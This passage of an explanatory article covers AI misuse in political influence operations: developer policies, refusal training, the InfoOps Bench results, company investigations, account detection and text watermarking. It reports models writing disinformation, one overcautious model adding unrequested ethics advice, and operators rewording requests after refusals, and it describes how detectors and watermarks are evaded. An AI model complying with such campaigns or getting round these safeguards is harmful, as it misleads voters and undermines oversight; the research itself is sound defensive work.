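In June 2024 Anthropic banned any use of Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It dropped the ban in its *Usage policy update* (2025), after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. A campaign can now have Claude write honest emails, but it may not hide who paid for a message or send voters automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin.

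Some of Anthropic's rules closely match the operations it has found. It forbids building or selling tools for deceptive campaigns, which is what the Malaysian platform's operators did. *Using agents according to our usage policy* also bans automated influence operations and artificial engagement such as fake likes. Another rule forbids planting content of disguised origin in the sources that AI systems draw on, as NewsGuard accuses the Pravda network of doing.

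Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires users to agree that they will not "use, or allow others to use" the model to promote disinformation, impersonate people without their consent or fake online engagement, among other things. Meta can't check whether people running their own copies comply. xAI's *Terms of Service* ban "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities" and refer users to a separate policy for the details. xAI promised to "maximize your control over how you use our Service" in a January 2025 version of its *Acceptable Use Policy*, which has since been replaced.

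### How a rule becomes a refusal

Publishing a policy doesn't change what a model writes, so developers also fine-tune the model on example requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals and offers of partial help. They can also write down principles and have a model judge which of several replies fits them best. Training then makes replies like the preferred one more probable. Because training only changes how probable each reply is, a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time.

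Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes this kind of training for political neutrality. The company rewards Claude for replies that reflect the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. It then repeats the neutrality instructions in the system prompt, which it adds to every conversation on Claude.ai.

A classifier separate from the model reads the prompt, the reply or both and estimates how likely they are to break a rule. The service can then block the reply or flag the account for review. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes a similar combination of automated systems and human reviewers.

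Developers can also change the output a user gets. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), requests for images that show election interference or might discourage voting now produce cartoon-like pictures. This allows political cartoons but makes it harder to pass off a picture as a news photograph. Text has no obvious equivalent, because a sentence looks the same whether a person or a machine wrote it.

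People do find ways around all these safeguards, and developers keep revising them in response.

### Fifty posts praising a minister

The Kenyan operation shows why a model may have trouble recognising this misuse. A request for 50 short posts praising a minister need not contain a false claim or mention a fake account. Anthropic found that the operator reused the template word for word to advertise retail brands, in one case with a link in every fifth post. A marketing agency could send either request in its normal work. The deception comes later, when accounts posing as unconnected citizens publish the posts.

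OpenAI's campaigning rule might not settle the matter either, since a minister in office is not necessarily a candidate. Its ban on fake comments would apply, but the model would have to detect that the comments were fake. The operator's instruction to make the posts look spontaneous was a clue, but advertisers also ask for copy that sounds natural, and refusing all such requests would block a lot of legitimate work.

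Missing context doesn't explain every failure. In the Bangladeshi operation the falsehood was in the text itself, and Claude still wrote it.

### What users did after a refusal

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan had six parts, including emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents and using fake accounts to stir up anger about the cost of living.

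At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six themes, omitting Inner Mongolia. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. They did not appear to come from its models, so the operators seem to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The campaign did badly, but probably not because of the refusal. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108. The operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days. The refusal can't have delayed them by much more than two weeks. OpenAI learned what happened after the refusal only because the user came back for help with the paperwork.

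In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused and that the operator switched to a story attributed to anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new story still named anyone. If it didn't, the refusal may have protected people from arrest or violence, which is far more valuable than delaying some memes.

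When Claude objected to the political weighting of the staff scores, the same operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring.

In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a dossier of invented allegations as material for political defamation and refused some of the work. It also objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the same capability. Someone who gets a refusal can usually reword the request, do the work by hand or try another model.

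### InfoOps Bench

These episodes can't show how often models refuse, because companies choose which ones to publish. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) is a better source. It tested 17 models from eight developers in July. Each week, its software collects about a million articles and posts from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states and extracts specific claims. One language model rates how much harm each claim would do if it were false and many people believed it. Another checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites.

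Each week, the software samples 50 claims from the most harmful ones, excluding any rated true. The researchers then ask every model to write content promoting each claim. They use four versions of the request, from a plain request for a social media post to more elaborate ones. None of the requests mentions propaganda or the claim's source.

A further model, Mistral Small 3.1, sorts the responses. It judges whether the response makes the claim more harmful (amplified), repeats it as given (preserved) or removes most of the harm (attenuated). The compliance rate is the share of responses in the first two groups:

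$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\text{amplified} + \text{preserved}}{\text{all judged responses}}$$

The table shows ten of the 17 models. Its last two columns come from control tests, described below.

| Model | Complied with state-media claims | Amplified the claim | Complied with harmless claims | Complied with claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% | 55% |
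| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 98% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 15.8% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 4.2% | 96% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 9.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% | 98% |

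Size doesn't explain the differences. Mistral's Ministral models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all complied about 90 per cent of the time. They also made most of the claims worse. In an earlier run, Ministral 8B added a line about weaponising deadly pathogens to the original claim.

The models often wrote a post without fully making the claim, which a count of refusals would miss. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it toned down the claim in 35 per cent of its responses and apparently omitted or contradicted it in about another 20 per cent. Opus 5 wrote a post in 56 per cent of cases but complied in far fewer, and it pointed out that the claim was false or doubtful in 81 per cent of cases.

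Across the models, the plain request got the most compliance, so an operator wouldn't have needed an elaborate cover story. Opus 4.8 complied about 3 per cent of the time, and its successor, Opus 5, complied about four times as often.

The small differences between the Claude models deserve little weight, because the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 7.7 per cent of responses, nearly as high as Haiku's whole compliance rate. The gap between Claude and Ministral is much too wide for that disagreement to explain. The benchmark measures only whether models will write the posts, not whether anyone would believe them.

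### The companies' own tests, and two earlier ones

Anthropic's own figures look much better. For its April 2026 election update, Anthropic tested Claude on 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time, or about one mistake in 600 requests.

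The models probably did better here because a request for election misinformation is easier to recognise than a request for a post about a claim of unknown origin. Anthropic also wrote both the policy and the test. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the scores fell to 94 per cent for Opus and 90 per cent for Sonnet.

Even 94 per cent leaves an opening for a persistent operator. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 6 per cent chance of getting an inappropriate response, the chance of at least one would be

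$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 71\%.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a similar one. Anthropic also adds monitoring and a system prompt once a model is in use, so this is only a rough guide.

OpenAI describes its rules and enforcement in its 2026 election post but gives no refusal rates, so it is hard to tell how well ChatGPT follows the ban on campaigning. The Mozilla Foundation tested an earlier version of the ban with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription and produced personalised ads for the US election in about five minutes.

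Schlicht (2024), in *Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation*, ran a larger test just before the 2024 US election. The test gave GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini 50 claims that fact-checkers had rated false, half about politics and half about health. When asked directly, the models rejected the claim or declined to answer in 149 of 150 cases. Schlicht then asked each model for convincing articles based on the claims, in four versions, for a total of 600 responses.

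Schlicht scored the responses from 0 to 4, with extra points for a missing disclaimer and for naming real people or organisations that the prompt had not mentioned. GPT-4o produced the most harmful disinformation by this measure. It had recognised almost all the claims as false, so ignorance can't have been the main problem. One person did the scoring, starting from scores GPT-4o suggested and changing about a quarter of them.

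### Topic, language and open weights

In Schlicht's test, Gemini was the safest model on politics and Copilot the safest on health. Schlicht attributes Gemini's result to precautions its developers took for the election. According to Futurism, a 2025 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that Llama, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok produced medical misinformation ten times out of ten when asked for it in an authoritative tone. Their answers included the false claims that HIV is airborne and that 5G causes infertility.

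Like NewsGuard, Quelle and colleagues found that some Chinese models avoid subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. They tested the models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests, and 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the requests about uncontroversial claims but only 18 per cent of those about claims critical of China.

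Kimi K3 showed a similar drop, partly because its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before they reached the model. Kimi's fairly low compliance with state-media claims may therefore be partly due to censorship. But GLM 5.2, also Chinese, responded to the two sets in almost the same way, so the pattern doesn't hold for every Chinese developer.

Much less is known about how language affects refusals. InfoOps Bench is entirely in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages, because safety training tends to work less well there. The Bangladeshi stories were in Bengali, which fits that expectation but is only one case. Weak training can also lead models to leave harmless questions unanswered. In the midterm test by Innovating for the Public Good, Spanish speakers were more likely than English speakers to get no answer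 to an ordinary voting question.

Open-weight models don't always refuse less often than hosted ones. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, complied about as often as Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is available only through hosted services. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B complied 14.5 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash, though the two differ in other ways.

The bigger difference is that, after release, someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can retrain it to refuse less and use it without a company filter. Quelle and colleagues reached all the models through OpenRouter, an online service, so their figures describe the models as hosted there, not as run locally. The people behind the Takaichi campaign had access to locally run Chinese models, which may be why ChatGPT's refusal mattered so little.

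### The cost of refusing too much

Models that refuse more propaganda requests also tend to comply with fewer harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model in InfoOps Bench, complied with only 70 per cent of the requests based on uncontroversial facts. Quelle and colleagues explain that it often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the post. These responses were not refusals, but a user who wanted a post about the Paris Olympics, for example, would have to delete the advice.

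A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Claude Sonnet 5 complied with 34.5 percentage points fewer of the state-media claims than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with 23 points fewer of the harmless ones. Suppose that one in every thousand requests for political posts came from an influence operation. Out of a million requests, switching from Sol's behaviour to Sonnet's would stop

$$1{,}000 \times 0.345 = 345$$

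more requests from operations, and would spoil

$$999{,}000 \times 0.23 \approx 230{,}000$$

more harmless ones, or about 670 for each request it stopped. The one in a thousand is a guess, and many of the spoiled replies would need only light editing. But legitimate users so outnumber operators that even a small increase in caution affects many more of them.

Satirists, novelists, researchers and fact-checkers are especially likely to run into refusals because they work with falsehoods. A satirist invents quotations from real politicians, and a fact-checker has to repeat a rumour to correct it. Researchers who study persuasion need models that will argue for false claims. GPT-5.2's tendency to argue against conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote is good for the public, but it would hinder anyone trying to measure how persuasive the model could be.

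Anthropic's policy permits parody, satire and fiction that are "clearly disclosed", and Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. But users add the disclosure, if they add it at all, after the model has written the text. A model asked for a fake speech by a president can't determine whether the speech will appear in a comedy show or on a forged news site, and one asked for 50 tributes to a minister can't determine who will post them.

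It makes sense to refuse when the text would be dangerous no matter who published it, such as a list of supposed militants or a false polling date presented as real. Refusing to write ordinary-looking political posts inconveniences many honest users and prevents little harm, since an operator can get the same text elsewhere or write it by hand. A developer can judge those requests better by looking at how someone uses an account over weeks, including whether they have asked for the same 50 posts in the voices of 50 different people.

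## Finding operations and banning accounts

Investigators at AI companies can study an account's history, so Anthropic may see a campaign's operators while they are still choosing targets and drafting material. A social network usually notices a campaign once its posts are circulating. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It also found more than 255 invented online identities that the operators had apparently not used yet. To learn what happened to the text an account generated, though, investigators have to connect private prompts with public posts.

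### From a tip to a ban

Anthropic's investigation of the Kenyan operation began when OpenAI told it about "recidivist activity", meaning that someone had come back to OpenAI's platform after being removed. Anthropic then looked for suspected coordinated activity in Kenya on its own service and found the operator's account. Of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found only one other through an outside tip, when the research group All Eyes on Wagner pointed it to the Russian network in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's own detection systems and investigators found the other seven.

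The next step is to review how the account has been used. The Kenyan operator repeatedly asked Claude for batches of 50 posts, and several times had it add a button for copying them all at once. A press office might make one such request, but the repetition and the instruction to make the posts look spontaneous made an innocent explanation much less likely.

Investigators then search the internet for the generated text. They may find an exact match, such as a Sputnik Africa post on X that reproduced Claude's wording in full. A near match, such as the RIA Novosti headlines that differed slightly from Claude's, is weaker evidence because two editors can word the same news alike. Even an exact match doesn't show how the text came to be posted. OpenAI found comments from the Fish Food operation on a range of X and Telegram accounts but could not confirm how they got there.

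To work out who is responsible for an operation, investigators rely on whatever the operators accidentally reveal. Anthropic identified the Iranian institutions partly from the official footers on their documents. Investigators can often establish only part of who was responsible.

| Operation | Evidence about who ran it | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan network | The operator used the same template to advertise shops under a marketing persona | The operator's real name and any client |
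| LKM network | A shared hosting identifier tied about 70 sites to one Claude account | The customers |
| Network linked to the MEK | At least four of the people involved worked for official media of the group's political front | How much control the leadership had |
| Tech and Tariffs | Prompts in Simplified Chinese that used the vocabulary of China's police | The institution |

Anthropic removed the Kenyan account and the organisation behind it. After a ban, a company may share indicators, such as web domains, account names and hosting addresses, so that others can search for them on their own services. For the LKM network, Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites with their matching X accounts.

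Finally, engineers build a detector from the operation's habits, which may stay the same when it changes accounts. The Bangladeshi program always asked for the same mix of headlines, stories and image prompts, so a detector could look for that combination. Anthropic listed the format among its public indicators, which helps other companies, but the operator can also read the list and change the mix.

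### Clio and hierarchical summarisation

People send Claude millions of messages a day, more than any team could read, and users have good reason to want them kept private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which AI models do most of the reading at Anthropic and analysts look at the patterns.

Clio first has a model describe each conversation, for example by its topic, and leave out private details. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters by a standard method called k-means, which tries to make this sum as small as possible:

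$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of one conversation, $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ is the average of its embeddings. The program assigns each conversation to the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the clusters stop changing. A model then gives each cluster a title and a summary, and the system groups them under broader headings. An analyst can browse the result as a map and colour it, for example, by the share of requests Claude refused.

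With Clio, an analyst doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were writing search engine spam with the free version of Claude, and banned them. The same method should help find operations like LKM's, whose articles also followed a formula and were meant to rank high in search results.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. The test shows Clio can sort conversations by topic, which is easier than spotting people who disguise what they are doing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

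The privacy rules can also hide an operation. Clio normally discards any cluster that comes from only a few accounts, so a cluster of one Kenyan operator's requests would disappear. For safety work, however, Anthropic can trace results back to accounts. The published usage figures also leave out API customers such as the Bangladeshi operator, so they provide little information about that kind of misuse.

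In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe another way to find harm that shows only across many interactions. They built it for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries. A summary of Claude registering one social media account would look harmless, but an overview of 200 such sessions would show someone opening accounts in bulk. They call the method early research.

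According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, tests before computer use launched showed that it could help people produce and distribute spam. The company therefore added an option to switch the feature off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. This is a sensible response when the evidence is weak, because losing one feature by mistake harms a user less than losing the whole account.

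### Why a flag is not enough

Influence operations are so rare among ordinary users that even an excellent detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that a service has 10 million accounts and that 1 in 100,000 runs an operation, which makes 100 accounts. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and real detectors are probably worse. The share of flagged accounts that really run an operation is

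$$\frac{99}{99 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}900} \approx \frac{99}{10{,}099} \approx 1\%.$$

A company that banned every flagged account would remove about 100 legitimate users for each operator. Having a person spend 15 minutes reviewing each flagged account instead would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one reviewer.

Catching the last operator would hardly change the result. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise the share of true cases to about 9 per cent. A second, independent kind of evidence would help even more. If investigators could match text to suspicious public posts for 90 per cent of the real operators, and for 1 per cent of the innocent accounts by coincidence, they would have about 89 real cases and 100 false ones left. Almost half of the remaining accounts would then be worth a full investigation.

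This arithmetic is also why tips are so valuable. OpenAI's tip about Kenya let Anthropic search a small group of accounts where the chance of an operation was far higher than 1 in 100,000.

### China's "cyber special operations"

A developer may learn most about an operation from its paperwork. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT had refused to help this user with a plan against Sanae Takaichi. The user had also asked it to polish regular status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

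According to one report, 300 operators worked on such campaigns in the user's province, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user described thousands of fake accounts, activity on more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics. Teams had supposedly tried running DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

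OpenAI could check some of the user's other claims against public evidence. The user wrote that operators had spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an invented obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had described such a campaign in 2023, and OpenAI found an X account from August of that year called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee". The user also mentioned a website that published dissidents' personal information under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase was in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation.

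An X account connected two campaigns. In November 2025 it posted the hashtag used against Takaichi. Its only earlier posts were nine replies in January, several of them insulting, to a tweet by Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li.

Other claims could not be checked against public evidence. The user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their statements were illegal, and had forged documents from an American county court to get an account taken down. Someone reporting to superiors has reason to exaggerate, so the staffing figures and claimed successes deserve more doubt than the tactics OpenAI could match to public activity.

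The public posts apparently did not come from OpenAI's models, so a detector that looked only for propaganda in ChatGPT's replies might have missed the whole effort.

### Returning users and other models

An operator whose account is banned can open another. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator, who had 29 accounts, to try again. Some operators also reach Claude through third-party services that hide their internet address.

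Banning an account quickly can also keep investigators from learning more about an operation. If OpenAI had closed the Takaichi planner's account on the day of the refusal, it might never have seen the later progress report. But someone whose account stays open can keep using the model, so investigators have to weigh what they might learn against the help they might be giving.

An operation can also split its work between models. Claude could not generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator probably used its image prompts with another company's model. OpenAI found five cartoons from the Takaichi campaign on one Pixiv account, four of them labelled as AI-generated, but apparently none came from OpenAI's models. Each developer may see only part of such an operation. Companies can combine what they see by sharing indicators if they host all the models, but no company can report how operators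 use an open-weight model on their own computers.

Outsiders can't tell what share of the operations on a company's own service it catches. OpenAI has exposed 30 in two and a half years, or about one a month. That would be 75% of them if there had been 40, but less than 1% if there had been 4,000. In their reports on influence operations, OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how many accounts they flagged or investigated, or how many bans they later reversed. A company that publishes no cases may have little misuse, or it may not be looking for it.

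### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta disclose different parts of the problem. In January 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group described how state-backed hackers and influence operators had used Gemini. It reported that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the influence operators' use. This breakdown by country is useful, but without the total it doesn't show how much misuse there was.

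In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft's reports on foreign interference in elections cover campaigns across the internet, whichever model the operators used, and focus more on targets and tactics than on misuse of Microsoft's own Copilot.

Meta's reports on covert networks on Facebook and Instagram include how many accounts and pages it removed and how many people followed them, figures that a model developer usually can't supply. Meta can also attribute operations from its own data, and OpenAI drew on Meta's 2023 finding that people associated with Chinese law enforcement were behind Spamouflage. But these reports cover Meta's social networks, not the use of its Llama models.

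### When OpenAI investigated its own critics

OpenAI's June 2026 report covered two operations, and OpenAI had a stake in both. One campaigned against data centres, which OpenAI needs in order to grow. Its operators had ChatGPT draw comic strips about capacity auctions, in which power companies bid to guarantee future supply, and based the strips on reporting by a legitimate regional newspaper. OpenAI was itself a target of the other operation, Tech and Tariffs, which it connected to the X accounts that posted the false story of a ChatGPT data leak.

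The evidence for that connection was weaker than usual. None of the accounts that complained of a leak seemed to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI had no prompts to match and relied on the accounts' public behaviour. They reposted material from the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. X had also independently suspended the accounts that quoted it. That makes coordination likely, but readers largely have to take OpenAI's word that no data leaked.

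OpenAI placed Tech and Tariffs in Category One. It published no rating for the data-centre campaign, but CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* that the two operations had received a 1 and a 2.

OpenAI reported on such small operations because they revealed what Chinese operators were trying, and because it hoped to help companies, governments and the public recognise similar attempts. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had seen a China-linked operation use its models in the data-centre debate. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told reporters that the debate predated the campaign and that he saw no sign the campaign had succeeded. He called the views on both sides reasonable but objected to foreigners posing as Americans to influence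 the debate.

Critics doubted OpenAI's framing more than its facts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called it a convenient story for developers facing local opposition, who could present building more data centres as a patriotic duty. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* objected to OpenAI's writing that the accounts "claimed" data centres were raising prices, because Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267 per cent nearby. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was not neutral but had not blamed foreign propaganda for the public's opposition.

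In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley accepted that fake accounts had posted the comics. He thought headlines had inflated a tiny failed campaign, and that there was no solid evidence that China's central government had directed it. He cited Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who argued that a government serious about covertly shaping this debate probably wouldn't use OpenAI's own product. That is a fair point, but the user who reported on "cyber special operations" also used ChatGPT, so carelessness doesn't rule out a link to the state.

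When the report came out, industry groups were already blaming China for resistance to data centres, as Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported five days earlier. Republicans in Congress had asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign propaganda. But a Gallup poll in March had found that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, according to Masley. Hardly anyone outside the campaign's own accounts noticed it, so it can't explain opposition on that scale.

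In August, Walker (2026) reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that X had identified 200,000 accounts it suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations. About 200 of them, or 0.1 per cent, had posted about data centres in a way that X thought could manipulate the debate. This supports OpenAI's claim that such accounts exist and Masley's claim that they are few. However, X has an interest in the debate, because its owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that need data centres. Walker's headline went well beyond the figures, though the article called the organic opposition "very real".

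These objections don't show that OpenAI was wrong about the fake accounts or their likely origin. The low ratings aren't suspicious in themselves, since OpenAI has reported on operations with little reach since 2024. But it went beyond reporting the deception when it called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership", which reads like lobbying. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would give the same prominence to a covert campaign in favour of data centres.

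### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic gives similar reasons for publishing, saying that it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and hopes other developers will recognise the patterns. It also benefits when people see AI as dangerous and Anthropic as careful. Its September report covers spying, influence operations and distillation, which is the training of another model on Claude's answers. Illicit distillation may create safety risks, but it also helps Anthropic's competitors.

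Anthropic also reported that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is limited evidence that their safeguards work, because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable 5 came out only in June. Fable 5 is also expensive, so an operator has little reason to pay for it for a task like writing 50 tweets.

The choice of cases is harder to judge. The nine influence operations came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. None came from the United States, which could reflect where the misuse was, where Anthropic looked or what it decided to publish. The nine included operations linked to a French advertising agency and to officials of the United Arab Emirates, so Anthropic wasn't only exposing governments hostile to Washington.

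Some of the evidence is more believable because it was against Anthropic's interests to publish it, such as the finding that Claude had written hundreds of invented news stories in Bengali. Outside work also supports parts of the report. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African network, and the Gulf surveillance system closely resembled a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Most of the other evidence is still private, but Anthropic could let a few independent researchers check it by showing them the prompts with personal details removed.

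## Marking and recognising AI-made content

An editor with a pitch from an unknown journalist, or a social network looking at a hundred similar comments, sees only the finished text or picture, not any prompts behind it. They can judge its style or look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the developer's software adds during generation. For pictures and recordings, they can also read provenance metadata, a signed record of how the file was made. Judging style needs no help from the developer, but watermarks and metadata work only if the developer added them and nothing has removed them since.

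### Detectors that judge style

*Style as a Confound*, a study of 13 detectors, separates those that use word statistics, those that use the probabilities a language model assigns to the text, and classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tests all of them on academic English by non-native writers, and one common measure explains why those writers are at risk. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

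$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Language models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But people writing in a second language also tend to use common words and constructions.

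In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average the detectors labelled 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated, and nearly 98 per cent were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors rarely misjudged essays by native speakers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that it had found a significant difference between the two groups only in texts under 300 words. That is some reassurance to students who write essays above that length, but most social media posts are under 300 words.

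OpenAI released its own classifier for AI-written text in January 2023. It caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written text. At those rates, if one comment in ten were AI-written, about three-quarters of the flagged comments would be written by humans. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

Detectors have improved a lot since then. In a 2025 comparison by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT's release, which were very unlikely to involve AI, and both rarely labelled them as AI. But both products also have a "mixed" label for partly AI-written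 text. Counting those labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false alarms about tenfold, so a detector's error rate doesn't mean much without its settings.

The good results also apply mainly to text that a model wrote from start to finish. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which detectors did badly on short segments, on text that a person and a model took turns writing, and on model-written sentences that a person had edited. Influence operations often produce text in these ways. Articles by the supposed Dr Manuel Godsin, for example, went through a manager who sent back edits.

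Short texts are hard to classify even when nobody has edited them. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) used human writing from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, and found that a single threshold chosen for all three gave very different false-alarm rates for each. A social network that banned people on such evidence would be punishing some of them for the kind of text they write. The paper proposes a detector that gives no result when the evidence is weak, and advises against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

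Operators can also evade detectors by changing a text's style. Wei and colleagues review attacks that keep a false claim but alter its wording, tone or signs of credibility.

### The green-list test

A watermark gives the developer a known pattern to look for, so detection doesn't rely on guesses about style. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model picks each token, software feeds the preceding tokens into a function that produces repeatable, random-looking numbers. It uses those numbers to put a fixed share of the vocabulary on a "green list", then slightly raises the scores of the tokens on it. The list changes from one position to the next, so the watermark doesn't keep boosting the same words.

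The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. Call the share of the vocabulary on the list $\gamma$, the number of tokens $T$ and the number of green tokens $g$. In unmarked text each token has a probability $\gamma$ of being green. If the tokens are independent, the expected count is $\gamma T$ and the variance is $T\gamma(1-\gamma)$. Dividing the surplus of green tokens by the standard deviation gives the test in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023):

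$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a passage of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, contains 130 green ones. Then

$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 4.2.$$

Unmarked text would do this once or twice in 100,000 passages. A comment of 20 tokens with 13 green ones has the same green share, but

$$z = \frac{13 - 10}{\sqrt{20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 1.3.$$

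Ordinary human comments would have at least that many green tokens about 13 per cent of the time, so the detector can't tell the difference. For a given share of green tokens, $z$ grows with the square root of the text's length. At 65 per cent green, a text needs about 178 tokens for $z$ to reach the threshold of 4. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives a false-alarm rate of about three in 100,000 at that threshold. The detector can therefore miss a short comment even if it would catch an article with the same share of green tokens.

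A stronger push towards green words would make shorter texts detectable but somewhat reduce the quality of the writing. Someone investigating a campaign could instead pool its posts. Ten comments like the one above together have 130 green tokens out of 200, which gives $z \approx 4.2$ again. The comments must differ, though, because repeated phrases produce the same colours each time and add no new evidence. The investigator also needs other clues to decide which comments belong together.

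### How SynthID-Text chooses words

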